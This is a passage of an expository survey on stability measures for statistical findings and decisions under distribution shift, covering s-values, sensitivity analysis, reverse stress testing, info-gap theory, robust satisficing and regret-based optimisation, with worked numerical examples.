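Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, ask how far a distribution must shift before a statistical finding disappears. The finding is a parameter θ, such as an average treatment effect or the slope of a regression line, and its stability value is

s = sup{exp(−D(Q‖P)) : θ(Q) = 0},

where D is the KL divergence. The exponential turns the distance into a number between 0 and 1. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift can bring the parameter to zero, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting can. Lower is therefore better, the opposite of I(τ). If θ is the gap between a tolerance and the expected loss, s is exactly e^(−I(τ)). At τ = 2, the exponential and normal losses compared earlier have s-values of 0.74 and 0.61.

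An analyst who cares only about the sign of an effect doesn't have to choose a tolerance, because the threshold is zero. The sign isn't always the right thing to test, because a job programme that raises earnings by less than it costs is a poor investment even if its effect is positive. The analyst can then use the programme's cost as the threshold instead of zero.

The s-value differs from a p-value, which concerns sampling error. For a normally distributed quantity with mean μ and standard deviation σ, s = exp(−μ²/2σ²). Suppose a drug lowers patients' blood pressure by an average of 0.2 standard deviations. In a trial of 10,000 patients, that average is 20 standard errors from zero, so chance can't explain it. But s is 0.98, because a shift with a divergence of only 0.02 brings the average to zero. A larger trial would lower the p-value but wouldn't change s.

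Gupta and Rothenhäusler expect people to use s-values mainly to rank findings. For those who want a threshold, they suggest from experience that a value above 0.6 signals instability. This is a strict standard for shifts of any kind, since the drug's average effect would have to be about five times as large to meet it.

A directional s-value is less strict because it lets only the distribution of one chosen variable change and keeps the distribution of everything else given that variable fixed. For an average, the calculation uses the mean among records with the same value of the chosen variable, as in the healthcare example. If the drug works on average in every age group, no change in the mix of ages can remove its effect, and the directional s-value for age is 0.

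Gupta and Rothenhäusler illustrate both versions with Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of 11 points each that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. All four have a regression slope of 0.5 with a p-value of 0.002.

| Dataset | s, any shift | s, shift in x only |
|---|---|---|
| 1: points scattered around a line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2: points on a smooth curve | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3: points on a line, with one outlier | 0 | 0 |
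| 4: ten points at the same x, one far away | 0 | 0 |

In dataset 2, y rises with x and then falls, so putting more weight on large values of x flattens the fitted line. In dataset 1, the average of y rises steadily with x, so changing the mix of x values does not change the slope. Only a change in how y depends on x could remove it.

The s-values of zero are less reliable. In dataset 3, the two points with the largest x are (13, 12.74) and (14, 8.84), and the line through them slopes downwards. Keeping only these two of the 11 points gives a divergence of ln 5.5, so the true s-value must be at least 0.18. Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn that for parameters like a slope, their search may stop before it finds the smallest shift, which would make s too low and the finding look too stable.

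In dataset 4 the zero is correct, but the slope depends entirely on one point. Ten points have x = 8, and the eleventh has x = 19 and a higher y than any of the others, so every reweighting that keeps it gives a rising line. If someone had typed 12.5 for that y when the true value was 7, the real slope would be zero, but no reweighting can represent that error.

In the 1970s, researchers randomly assigned 297 of 722 people to a job programme, which raised their 1978 earnings by an estimated $820 on average. Gupta and Rothenhäusler found that a shift in age, education or earlier earnings alone could make the average effect negative. Two subsets of the participants that differed in such characteristics had estimated effects of $1,637 and −$848. Each estimate has a standard error of about $660, so part of the gap may be due to chance.

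They then tried to estimate the effect in the first subset from a sample made up mostly of the second. Reweighting that sample to match the first subset's average age, education and earlier earnings brought the estimate closer to the right answer. The test was somewhat easy because they had chosen those three characteristics using the full data, including the people they tested on. But it suggests that an agency taking the programme to a new city could use directional s-values to decide which few averages to collect there first.

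### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Gupta and Rothenhäusler describe the s-value as a version of sensitivity analysis, which goes back to a dispute over smoking. By the 1950s, studies had found that cigarette smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to develop cancer. In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues asked how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain the difference if smoking had no effect.

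Suppose a share f₁ of smokers and a share f₀ of non-smokers have the gene, and that the risk of cancer is a with it and b without it. The ratio of the two groups' risks is then

(b + f₁(a − b)) / (b + f₀(a − b)),

which can never exceed f₁/f₀. To explain a ninefold risk, the gene must be at least nine times as common among smokers. If more than one non-smoker in nine had it, the explanation would fail, because more than 100% of smokers would need to have it.

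The ninefold figure is a minimum, and it is enough only if people without the gene never get lung cancer. Ding and VanderWeele derived a sharper limit in 2016. If the hidden cause multiplies the risk of disease by m and is p times as common among the exposed, it can explain a risk ratio of at most mp/(m + p − 1). A gene that multiplied the risk of cancer by 20 would have to be 15.5 times as common among smokers. To report a single number, an analyst can set m and p equal, which gives 17.5 for smoking.

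The argument is persuasive largely because of these units. A doctor can compare a ninefold difference in how common a gene is among smokers and nonsmokers with known differences between the two groups. It would be hard to make that comparison with a KL divergence.

In medical trials, the fragility index counts how many patients' outcomes would have to change for a result to lose statistical significance. If one of 100 treated patients dies and nine of 100 untreated patients die, the p-value is 0.02. One more death in the treated group raises the p-value to 0.06, so the fragility index is 1.

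### Moving records as well as reweighting them

Changing a patient's outcome or correcting a typing error alters a record's value but not its weight. In *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024) measure stability against both changed values, which they call data corruptions, and changed weights, which they call sub-population shifts.

Every record starts with a weight w of 1, and the average weight must stay at 1. The cost of changing a record is

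θ₁ · w · (distance moved)² + θ₂ · (w ln w − w + 1).

The method treats the labels as reliable, so only the model's inputs can change. Stability is the lowest average cost at which the weighted average loss reaches the tolerance.

The two cost parameters set the prices of the two kinds of change. If θ₁ is infinite, records can't move, and the result is θ₂ times the KL stability I(τ). If θ₂ is infinite, the weights can't change, and the adversary can only move records. Between these extremes, the calculation is still a search for one number, h:

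sup over h ≥ 0 of hτ − θ₂ ln E_P[e^(R_h/θ₂)].

This resembles the formula for I(τ), but with R_h in place of the loss. For each record, R_h is the highest value of h times the loss minus the penalty for moving the record, over all the positions where the adversary could put it. The adversary therefore moves each record to the position that gives this highest value, then gives the most weight to the records with the highest R_h. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the adversary moves only correctly classified records that are close enough to the boundary between the model's two predictions.

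Blanchet and colleagues tested this on California census data, using a small neural network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They trained the network in three ways. Ordinary training minimised average loss, adversarial training prepared the model for changes in its inputs, and tilted training gave more weight to records with high losses. Adversarial and tilted training both produced more stable models than ordinary training. Adversarial training did better when changing inputs carried a low penalty, and tilted training did better when reweighting records did.

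This confirms that the two parameters work as intended, but it is weak evidence about real shifts. Each training method did best against the kind of change it was designed for, and the score came from the stability measure itself.

In a second experiment, whose result could be checked independently, Blanchet and colleagues let only one input change at a time. They found that the models were unusually sensitive to whether a person was recorded as American Indian. The neural network was 82% accurate overall but 72% accurate for the racial group it did worst on. Adversarial training that changed only the sensitive input markedly improved accuracy for that group, more than adversarial training on all the racial inputs did.

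The combined measure covers more kinds of failure, but the analyst must decide how much movement counts relative to reweighting. Suppose two systems have normally distributed losses and a tolerance one unit above their mean loss. System A's loss has a standard deviation of 1 and rises by 2 for each unit that an input moves. System B's loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 and rises by 0.5 per unit. For a slope b and a standard deviation σ, the formula gives a stability of 1/(b²/θ₁ + 2σ²/θ₂).

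| θ₁ (moving) | θ₂ (reweighting) | Stability of A | Stability of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.055 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.067 | 0.084 |
| 0.2 | Infinite | 0.050 | 0.800 |

Blanchet and colleagues use both middle settings, which rank the two systems in opposite orders. Their experiments keep 1/θ₁ + 1/θ₂ fixed at 5, so lowering the penalty on one kind of change raises it on the other, but this rule doesn't determine how to balance the two. An analyst who knows how the data were collected may have some basis for choosing. Movement matters more if staff type in measurements by hand, and reweighting does if the population is changing.

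*Evidence, Calibration, and Stability* (Hait, 2026) treats this scaling as part of the scientific claim. The analyst lists the ways an analysis could be wrong, declares how large a departure of each kind counts as one unit, and finds the smallest combination that reverses the conclusion. Suppose a result clears its threshold by 3, and one unit of measurement error removes 1 while one unit of bias from missing data removes 2. Reversing the result would take 3 units of measurement error alone or 1.5 units of missing-data bias alone, but the smallest combination of the two that reverses it is at a distance of 3/√(1² + 2²), or about 1.34. Declaring the units lets readers dispute them, but the units may still be wrong.

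### Starting from a bank's failure

A reverse stress test starts with an unacceptable outcome and searches for scenarios that would produce it, whereas an ordinary stress test starts with a scenario, such as a recession, and calculates a bank's losses. The 2018 version of *Reverse Stress Testing*, a set of rules from Britain's bank supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority, required firms to test their business plans "to failure". A firm had to identify circumstances that would make its plan unviable, assess how likely they were, and act if the risk exceeded its own stated tolerance.

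In 2026, the European Central Bank's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* required 110 banks to describe geopolitical events that would lower their ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets by at least 300 basis points, or 3 percentage points. About a quarter of the banks included a conflict in the Middle East, and others chose trade disputes, cyberattacks or an escalation of the war in Ukraine.

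The ECB based the target on past capital losses. Among European banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points. The target has the form of a tolerance, but it represents a serious crisis rather than the point at which a particular bank would fail.

Some banks needed much more severe shocks than others to reach 300 basis points. The ECB points out that such a bank may really have low risk, or its models may not respond enough to the scenario. A stability estimate that is infinite because the sample contains no large losses is ambiguous in the same way. The ECB also asked for the scenario most relevant to each bank rather than the most likely one, so the exercise had no common measure of distance even though every bank had the same target.

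According to *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (2026), the dominant approach to reverse stress testing looks for the most likely combination of risk factors given an extreme loss. *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios* (Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues, 2009) measures plausibility by the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far the risk factors are from their expected values, in standard deviations and adjusted for correlation. Suppose growth and house prices have a correlation of 0.8. A fall of two standard deviations in both has a distance of 2.1, but a fall of two in one and an equal rise in the other has a distance of 6.3 and is less plausible, because the two usually move together.

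Breuer and colleagues search forwards, fixing a distance and finding the worst expected profit within it. Their example uses loan portfolios worth €1 million each, some in euros and some in Swiss francs, all lent to borrowers with euro incomes. A 3% fall in GDP, at a distance of 5.42, barely changed the expected profit of €16,000 on franc loans to weaker borrowers. The worst scenario at the same distance turned it into a loss of €98,000. The main danger was the exchange rate, which a bank that tested only the recession would have missed. The exchange rate alone accounted for 65% of the worst-case loss at a distance of 4 and 77% at a distance of 6, and most of the rest came from several risk factors moving together.

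Repeating the search at several distances answers the reverse question as well. These are the worst expected profits in euros:

| Largest distance allowed | Franc loans, weaker borrowers | Franc loans, stronger borrowers | Euro loans, weaker borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,400 | 14,855 | 15,482 |
| 4 | −26,084 | 13,859 | 14,458 |
| 6 | −136,000 | −135,203 | 12,676 |

If the bank's tolerance is an expected profit of zero, the smallest harmful scenario for franc loans lies between 2 and 4 for weaker borrowers and between 4 and 6 for stronger ones. The euro loans stay profitable throughout.

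The tolerance can also change which exchange-rate movement is most harmful. For stronger borrowers, the worst scenario at a distance of 4 is a weaker franc, which reduces the euro value of the interest margin. At a distance of 6, it is a much stronger franc, which makes the debts too large to repay. A bank that feared insolvency but set its tolerance at a profit of €14,000 might therefore hedge against the wrong movement.

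If the risk factors are normally distributed and the loss is a weighted sum of them, the most likely scenario with a loss of τ is also the mean of the KL-closest distribution with an expected loss of τ. The KL divergence of that distribution from the original is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the scenario and the original mean. *Stressing Dynamic Loss Models* (2022) uses the term "reverse stress testing" for the search over distributions. This search gives the bank a complete stressed model instead of a single scenario.

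### Info-gap theory and the dependence on an estimate

Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed info-gap theory for decisions in which nobody can assign probabilities. The analyst starts with an estimate ũ of an unknown quantity u and a family of sets U(r). At r = 0 the set contains only ũ, and it grows as r increases. If R(x, u) is the loss from decision x, its robustness is

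r̂(x, τ) = max{r : R(x, u) ≤ τ for every u in U(r)}.

r̂ is the largest error in the estimate that the decision can withstand without its loss exceeding the tolerance. Ben-Haim usually writes this with a minimum reward instead of a maximum loss.

Suppose a builder estimates that a material will cost 1 per unit, and the actual price turns out to be u. One design costs u in total and another costs 0.8 + 0.5u. With a budget of 2, the first design stays within budget until the price is 100% above the estimate, and the second until it is 140% above. The second is therefore more robust, even though it costs more at the estimated price. With a budget of 1.5, the figures are 50% and 40%, so the first design is more robust.

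Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, objects that the method is unsuited to the severe uncertainty for which Ben-Haim recommends it. r̂ depends only on the region around the estimate, up to the first failure, and there is no special reason to focus on that region if the estimate may be badly wrong. For example, if the estimate is 1, decision A fails only when u is between 2 and 2.1, and decision B fails whenever u is above 2.4, then info-gap theory ranks B higher, with a robustness of 1.4 against 1. But if u could be anywhere from 0 to 10, A fails in 1% of that range and B in 76%.

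Ben-Haim replies that the sets grow without limit, so the analysis doesn't assume that the truth lies close to the estimate. The analyst has no better starting point, and can examine r̂ at many tolerances before deciding. This reply answers the charge that info-gap theory imposes a fixed neighbourhood, but it doesn't help with A and B, because the search still stops at the first failure, however large the sets may become.

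Narrow bands of failure like A's cannot arise in the same way for I(τ). Expected loss changes linearly as P is mixed with another distribution Q, so if a mixture of the two breaches the tolerance, Q does too. An average treatment effect behaves the same way when only the mix of patients changes. A regression slope is different because it can be positive in each of two hospitals but negative in their pooled records. Stress scenarios can also have bands of failure. For example, a bank whose insurance pays out only once a currency has fallen by 10% might fail after an 8% fall but survive a 15% fall.

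Sniedovich's concern about the starting point applies to all of these measures and to shift budgets. The distance from P to the nearest harmful distribution doesn't show how many of the more distant ones are harmful. Namkoong and colleagues similarly concede that stability may be uninformative if the real shift doesn't resemble the worst-case tilt.

The concern is less serious when P comes from plenty of data, because P then describes a real environment accurately, whereas ũ may be little more than a guess. The distance from P to the target is still uncertain. If the target is a hospital with different patients and equipment, an analyst would learn more from a few of its records than from a precise estimate of I(τ) at the original hospital.

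Cornfield and his colleagues also started from a doubtful assumption, that no hidden cause was at work. Critics could reject that assumption and still use the ninefold requirement, by looking for a gene or habit that met it.

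## Optimising for a tolerance: robust satisficing

A tolerance can guide the choice of a decision as well as score one that already exists. Long, Sim and Zhou (2022), in *Robust Satisficing*, propose a model for this. Satisficing is Herbert Simon's word from the 1950s for accepting a result that is good enough instead of searching for the best. In the model, a manager states a tolerance τ, and a computer looks for the decision whose loss rises above τ most slowly as the distribution moves away from the data:

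minimise k ≥ 0 over decisions x, subject to

E_Q[h(x, ξ)] − τ ≤ k·d(Q, P) for every distribution Q.

Here h(x, ξ) is the loss from decision x when an uncertain quantity turns out to be ξ, and d is a distance between distributions. The left-hand side is the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the tolerance. The right-hand side is an allowance proportional to the shift. The inequality has to hold for every distribution Q, so there is no ambiguity set. When Q = P the allowance is zero, so the decision has to meet the tolerance on the data.

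In terms of the worst-case loss, the same constraint is W(r) ≤ τ + kr for every r. DRO picks the decision with the lowest W at one chosen r. Robust satisficing picks the decision whose whole W curve fits under the flattest straight line starting at τ when r = 0. The slope of that line is the fragility k.

### A cost shared between a market and a contract

A firm needs one unit of a service. It can buy a share x on the open market, where the cost per unit, ξ, has averaged 1, cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit. It buys the rest under a contract at a fixed cost of 2 per unit. Based on the past average market cost, its expected total cost is x + 2(1 − x), or 2 − x.

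A Wasserstein shift of size r can raise the mean market cost by at most r, so the worst-case loss is 2 + x(r − 1). The DRO solution is therefore x = 1 for any budget below 1 and x = 0 for any budget above 1.

Now let the firm state a tolerance of 1.2 instead. Meeting it on the data requires 2 − x ≤ 1.2, so x must be at least 0.8. The worst-case loss must also stay below the line:

2 − x + xr ≤ 1.2 + kr for every r ≥ 0.

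When r is very large, this can hold only if k is at least x. When x is at least 0.8, k = x is also enough. The lowest possible k is therefore 0.8, at x = 0.8, the smallest share that meets the tolerance. For any tolerance τ between 1 and 2, the answer is x = k = 2 − τ.

| Rise in mean market cost | Expected cost, x = 1 | Expected cost, x = 0.8 | Expected cost, x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
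| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

The mixed purchase costs 0.2 more than full exposure if nothing changes and 0.4 less if the mean rises by 3. A firm that knew the size of the rise would never strictly prefer the mixture, but a firm that doesn't know may value having some of each. A small change in the tolerance changes the share only slightly, whereas DRO switches from one extreme share to the other at r = 1. DRO can return a share of 0.8 only at that point, where all shares are equally good.

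### Checking every distribution at once

The constraint covers infinitely many distributions, but with the Wasserstein distance it reduces to one calculation per record. Ramachandra, Rujeerapaiboon and Sim (2021), in *Robust Conic Satisficing*, go through the steps. If the inequality holds for the cheapest plan for turning P into Q, whose cost is the Wasserstein distance, it also holds for every more expensive plan, so "for every Q" can become "for every plan". A plan may spread a record's probability over several destinations, but this never does more damage than sending all of it to the single worst one. The constraint therefore becomes

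(1/n) Σᵢ sup over z of {h(x, z) − k·|z − ξᵢ|} ≤ τ,

where ξ₁, …, ξₙ are the records. The imagined adversary may move each record anywhere, but pays k for every unit of distance. In the firm's problem, raising a record by one unit adds x to the loss and costs the adversary k. If k is below x, the adversary gains by moving records without limit and the left-hand side is infinite. At k = x there is nothing to gain, and the left-hand side is the ordinary average, 2 − x.

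DRO over a Wasserstein ball leads to almost the same formula, except that the analyst fixes r and the computer finds the best k. Li, Xu and Zhan (2024), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing*, note that the satisficing version needs fewer assumptions, because Q is unrestricted and the proof doesn't need a duality theorem. Ramachandra and colleagues regard the two approaches as computationally equivalent.

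### What fragility measures

Stability I(τ) is the size of shift at which the loss reaches the tolerance. Fragility k limits how far the loss can exceed the tolerance per unit of shift. At k = 0.8, the firm's loss exceeds its tolerance by at most 0.8 if the mean market cost rises by 1, and by at most 2.4 if it rises by 3.

Li, Xu and Zhan prove that if the loss never changes by more than L per unit change in the outcome, the lowest k is at most L. A penalty of L per unit of distance is enough to cancel any increase in loss from moving a record. The bound holds for every tolerance that some decision meets on the data.

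Fragility also provides a statistical guarantee. Suppose, for illustration, that the source distribution lies within 0.1 of the sample with 95% probability and within 0.15 with 99% probability. The firm's expected cost under the source distribution is then at most 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.28 with at least 95% probability, and at most 1.32 with at least 99% probability. Ramachandra and colleagues point out that such a bound holds for every radius, so the analyst does not have to pick a confidence level before optimising.

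Li, Xu and Zhan extend their guarantees to target environments that differ from the source by raising the limit by a multiple of the distance between the two. If that distance is 0.5, the firm's 95% limit rises by another 0.4, to 1.68. A limit for a particular target therefore still depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance, but the firm no longer needs to know it to choose x.

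### Where the tolerance comes from

Li, Xu and Zhan, like Namkoong and colleagues, see an advantage in starting from a tolerance, because τ can stand for an anticipated cost, whereas a radius is hard to translate into real-world values. In *Strengthened and Faster Linear Approximation to Joint Chance Constraints with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2024) accept that a Wasserstein radius has a clear meaning, but expect that people with other backgrounds, such as power-system operators, may find it easier to name a cost they can bear.

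*Robust Satisficing Gaussian Process Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* (Saday, Yıldırım and Tekin, 2025) gives a medical example. A patient with type 1 diabetes tells the clinician how much carbohydrate a meal will contain, and the clinician sets the insulin dose. In the paper's simulation, the actual amount of carbohydrate typically differs from the announced amount by about two slices of bread. A clinician may not know the size of that error, but does know what blood glucose level to aim for. Saday and colleagues concede that choosing a target can be hard without such expertise.

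A household budget or a clinical range exists before anyone builds a model. When there is no such number, Long, Sim and Zhou suggest setting the tolerance a chosen percentage above the lowest average loss on the data:

τ = (1 + ε) × min over x of E_P[h(x, ξ)].

The firm's lowest average cost is 1, so ε = 20% gives the tolerance of 1.2 used above. The manager is now choosing how much extra to pay for protection rather than what loss would be unacceptable. Many managers could say whether they could afford a 20% higher expected cost, but they won't know how much protection it buys until someone solves the optimisation problem.

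The percentage rule also depends on which costs the firm counts in the loss. If it includes an unavoidable cost of 1, the lowest average loss becomes 2 and a 20% margin is 0.4, so the market share falls from 0.8 to 0.6. With an unavoidable cost of 4, the margin is 1 and the firm buys nothing on the market. Yet the fixed cost doesn't affect which purchase is wiser. A percentage margin also fails for a classifier that makes no errors on its training data, because its lowest loss is zero and so the margin is zero too. In such cases an absolute margin makes more sense.

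Sampling error can also make the tolerance too low for any decision to meet. In the earlier example of ten decisions that each have a true expected loss of 1, the lowest sample average is typically about 0.85. A tolerance 10% above that is 0.935, which none of them meets even under the source distribution. The inequality with k still holds, but the manager may wrongly believe that the firm will stay within the tolerance if nothing changes.

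Usefully, the rule's protection does not fade as records accumulate, whereas radii based on sampling error shrink towards zero. At ε = 20%, the firm chooses x = 0.8 whether it has a hundred records or a million, as long as the average market cost stays at 1. The premium also persists. Li, Xu and Zhan show that in large samples the expected loss at the source lies between the best achievable loss and (1 + ε) times that loss, so the firm may keep paying up to 20% extra even if the environment never changes.

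Raising τ increases protection, which can confuse people who think a strict target is safer. If the firm's board tightens the tolerance from 1.2 to 1, the model moves the whole purchase to the market and fragility rises from 0.8 to 1.

### Maximising the radius at which the target holds

A manager who wants to stay within a limit as the shift grows may instead prefer the decision that keeps W(r) ≤ τ up to the largest r. This is the decision with the highest stability, which is called robustness in info-gap theory.

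The two rules can recommend opposite decisions. At a tolerance of 1.2, a market share of x keeps the firm's worst-case cost within the tolerance for shifts up to r = 1 − 0.8/x, which is 0.2 for x = 1 and zero for x = 0.8. Maximising the radius therefore puts everything on the market, while minimising k selects x = 0.8, which only just meets the tolerance even without a shift. Because the market cost has no upper limit, k depends on how fast the cost grows at very large shifts, and a small amount of headroom below the tolerance doesn't affect it. A smaller market share slows that growth, so minimising k reduces the share until no headroom is left.

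Saday and colleagues connect the two rules with an exponent p. Their adversary moves a single point rather than a distribution, but the idea carries over to distributions if the allowance is (k·d)^p instead of k·d. At p = 1 this is the original model. As p grows, the allowance shrinks towards zero for shifts smaller than 1/k and grows very large for shifts above it. In the limit, minimising k maximises 1/k, the radius within which the target holds.

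For the firm's purchase at a tolerance of 1.6, the results are:

| Power p | Market share x | Expected cost with no shift | Largest shift that keeps the cost within 1.6 | Expected cost if the market mean rises by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| Infinite | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The right rule depends on the consequences of exceeding the tolerance. If exceeding it makes a lender call in the firm's debts, the size of the overrun hardly matters and the firm should maximise the radius. If the firm can cover an overrun but larger ones do more harm, minimising k fits better. In a test on an artificial function, Saday and colleagues found that maximising the radius was better at reaching the target, while minimising k was better at limiting the shortfall when the target was out of reach. Intermediate values of p allow a compromise, but the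 analyst then has to choose p.

Zhou and colleagues maximise the radius of the Wasserstein ball in problems where reliability is the main concern, such as deciding which power stations to run tomorrow. The operator sets the highest acceptable cost and the highest acceptable chance of breaching the system's limits, for instance 5%. The computer finds a schedule within that cost that keeps the chance at or below 5% over the largest possible ball.

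Zhou and colleagues compare this with fixing the radius and minimising the chance of a breach. Both versions allow the same set of schedules when their limits match, but treating the radius as the unknown keeps the constraints linear, which makes the problem easier to solve. It also gave slightly more reliable schedules on fresh data, and they recommend it for both reasons. Setting a cost limit saves the operator from choosing a radius, but the operator still has to choose the acceptable chance of a breach.

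### Measuring deviations from a forecast

A grocer who forecasts tomorrow's demand from the weather and current promotions cares about errors in that forecast, not the spread of demand over the past year. Sim et al. (2022), in *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing*, build the satisficing model around a prediction model. They combine its forecast with its past errors to form the nominal distribution, and add protection against errors in its coefficients.

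Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, propose a version that works with any forecasting model and needs no distribution. A score s measures how far an outcome ξ falls from its forecast, for example as the error divided by its usual size. The method minimises k subject to

h(x, ξ) − τ ≤ k·s(ξ) for every possible outcome ξ.

This limits the loss from a single outcome, whereas the original model limits an expected loss. The score can weight errors differently depending on their direction, so a grocer who worries more about empty shelves than waste can give more weight to demand above the forecast.

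Zhao and colleagues prove that their k satisfies a set of axioms for fragility measures. Like coherent risk measures, k is monotone, subadditive and positively homogeneous, but unlike them, it is not translation invariant. Adding a constant to the loss may leave k unchanged, or make it infinite by pushing the loss at the forecast above the tolerance.

Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to forecasts, turns k into a probability statement. The analyst calculates a score for each held-out record and sorts the scores. With 99 records, the next outcome's score is at or below the 90th smallest with at least 90% probability, provided the new case and the held-out records are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Suppose the firm forecasts a market cost of 1 and uses the absolute error as the score. If the 90th smallest score is 0.5, buying a share of 0.8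 costs at most 1.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.6 with at least 90% probability.

The analyst can also choose an amount of overrun and bound the probability of exceeding it. If k times the score exceeds that amount in 6% of 1,000 held-out records, the chance that the next loss exceeds the tolerance by more than that amount is at most 9.9%, with 95% confidence. The extra 3.9 percentage points allow for sampling error. This calculation requires independent records from one unchanged distribution.

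A shift breaks these conditions. The line τ + k·s(ξ) still limits the cost of every outcome, but the old scores no longer show how often large errors occur. If forecast errors double, the firm's 90% limit should rise from 1.6 to 2.0, but the firm could not tell this from the held-out records.

Zhao and colleagues compared their conformal method with the distributional version on a problem of buying items of uncertain value within a budget. They used 40 past samples, 1,000 test cases, and targets between 50% and 95% of what perfect foresight would achieve. As the targets became stricter, the distributional version more often had no solution, while the conformal version had one in most cases. However, the distributional version used past values but not the features of the case at hand, so the result is better evidence for centring the decision on a forecast than for the conformal score.

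### When no finite fragility exists

A satisficing problem has no solution if the tolerance τ is below the lowest average loss on the data. The firm cannot reach a tolerance of 0.9, because its lowest average loss is 1, at x = 1. Raising the tolerance enough makes the problem solvable.

A more serious objection is that the problem may have no solution at any tolerance, because some losses grow faster than the shift. If the loss is ξ², as when the cost of delay grows with the square of waiting time, moving one record in a hundred from 0 to t produces a Wasserstein distance of t/100 and raises the average loss by t²/100. Each unit of shift therefore adds t to the loss, so no fixed k is large enough for every t.

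DRO has the same difficulty, because with an unlimited range of outcomes the worst-case squared loss is infinite for any positive Wasserstein budget of this kind. Changing to KL divergence does not always help. A Pareto loss has no finite k under KL, for the same reason that its stability is zero. An exponential loss with mean 1 has a fragility of about 3.2 at a tolerance of 1.2, but no finite fragility at a tolerance of exactly 1. Its worst-case loss rises so steeply near r = 0 that no straight line starting at a loss of 1 when r = 0 can stay above it.

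One remedy is to replace the distance in the guarantee with its square. Ramachandra and colleagues include this as a case of their general model. For the loss ξ² and a tolerance set a fraction ε above its average, the lowest k is then (1 + ε)/ε, or 6 at ε = 20% and 3 at ε = 50%. The guarantee becomes looser for large shifts. At k = 6, the loss can exceed the tolerance by at most 0.06 if every record moves by 0.1, but by up to 24 if every record moves by 2.

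The analyst can instead put an upper limit on the outcomes. If ξ lies between 0 and 10, the steepest slope of ξ² is 20, so k never has to exceed 20. If the limit is 100, k may have to be as high as 200. This works well when the limit is physical, such as the capacity of a pipe, but an analyst who invents a limit is guessing the largest possible outcome instead of the size of the shift.

Even when a finite k exists, a computer may be unable to find it. Long and colleagues provide workable versions for linear problems, including ones in which the manager makes a further decision after seeing the outcome. For most nonlinear losses, Ramachandra and colleagues replace the exact constraint with a stricter one that is easier to check. Any decision that satisfies the stricter constraint also satisfies the original, although its true fragility may be lower than the calculated value. The stricter problem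 can lack a solution even when the original has one, as happened when they applied a standard way of rewriting nonlinear functions. They therefore developed another method, which represents the loss exactly only over a chosen range of values. Under their conditions, which include a suitably shaped limit on the outcomes, the resulting problem has a solution for every tolerance above the lowest average loss on the data.

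## Keeping losses near the best possible at every size of shift

When the firm uses DRO to split its purchase between a market and a contract, it gets the best split for one size of shift. If the firm doesn't know the size, it can compare each split with the best one at every size and look for a split that is never much worse.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, call this shortfall adversarial regret. For a decision x and a shift of size r, it is

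A(x, r) = W(x, r) − min over x′ of W(x′, r),

where W(x, r) is the worst-case loss of x at budget r. The second term is the worst-case loss of a planner who knew the size of the shift in advance and used DRO with exactly that budget.

The firm's worst-case cost is 2 + x(r − 1), where x is the share it buys on the market. The lowest worst-case cost is 1 + r for shifts up to 1 and stays at 2 for larger ones. The last four columns show adversarial regret.

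| Shift r | Lowest worst-case cost | x = 1 | x = 0.8 | x = 1/3 | x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 0.67 | 0 |

Buying everything on the market is best for small shifts but costs up to 2 more than the minimum at r = 3. Buying 1/3 on the market is among the best choices only at r = 1, where every share costs the same, but it never costs more than 0.67 above the minimum.

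### Limiting regret over a range of sizes

Kurtz and van Parys's method, GARO, looks for the decision with the lowest bound on adversarial regret:

minimise c ≥ 0 over decisions x, subject to

A(x, r) ≤ c·φ(r) for every r in a chosen range.

The rate function φ sets how much regret is acceptable at each size of shift r. If φ(r) = 1, the guarantee is absolute, and the decision's worst-case loss never exceeds the lowest possible worst-case loss by more than c. If φ(r) is that lowest possible loss, the guarantee is relative, and c = 0.5 means the decision's worst-case loss is never more than 50% above it.

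Suppose the firm considers shifts from 0 to 3 and uses the constant rate. For any share x, regret is largest at one end of the range. It is 1 − x at r = 0 and 2x at r = 3. Both equal 2/3 at x = 1/3, and any other share makes one of them larger. With the relative rate, the firm buys half on the market, and its worst-case cost is never more than 50% above the minimum.

In harder problems, the analyst can solve the DRO problem at each radius on a grid, then find the decision with the lowest bound across the grid. If the worst-case loss and the rate function change smoothly enough with r, the error from using a grid shrinks in proportion to the spacing.

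A choice with low regret can still have a high loss. At r = 3, buying a third on the market has a worst-case cost of 2.67. If the firm would go bankrupt at any cost above 2.5, it should buy at most a quarter on the market, even though its largest regret would then be 0.75.

### Ordinary regret can be worse than ignoring the shift

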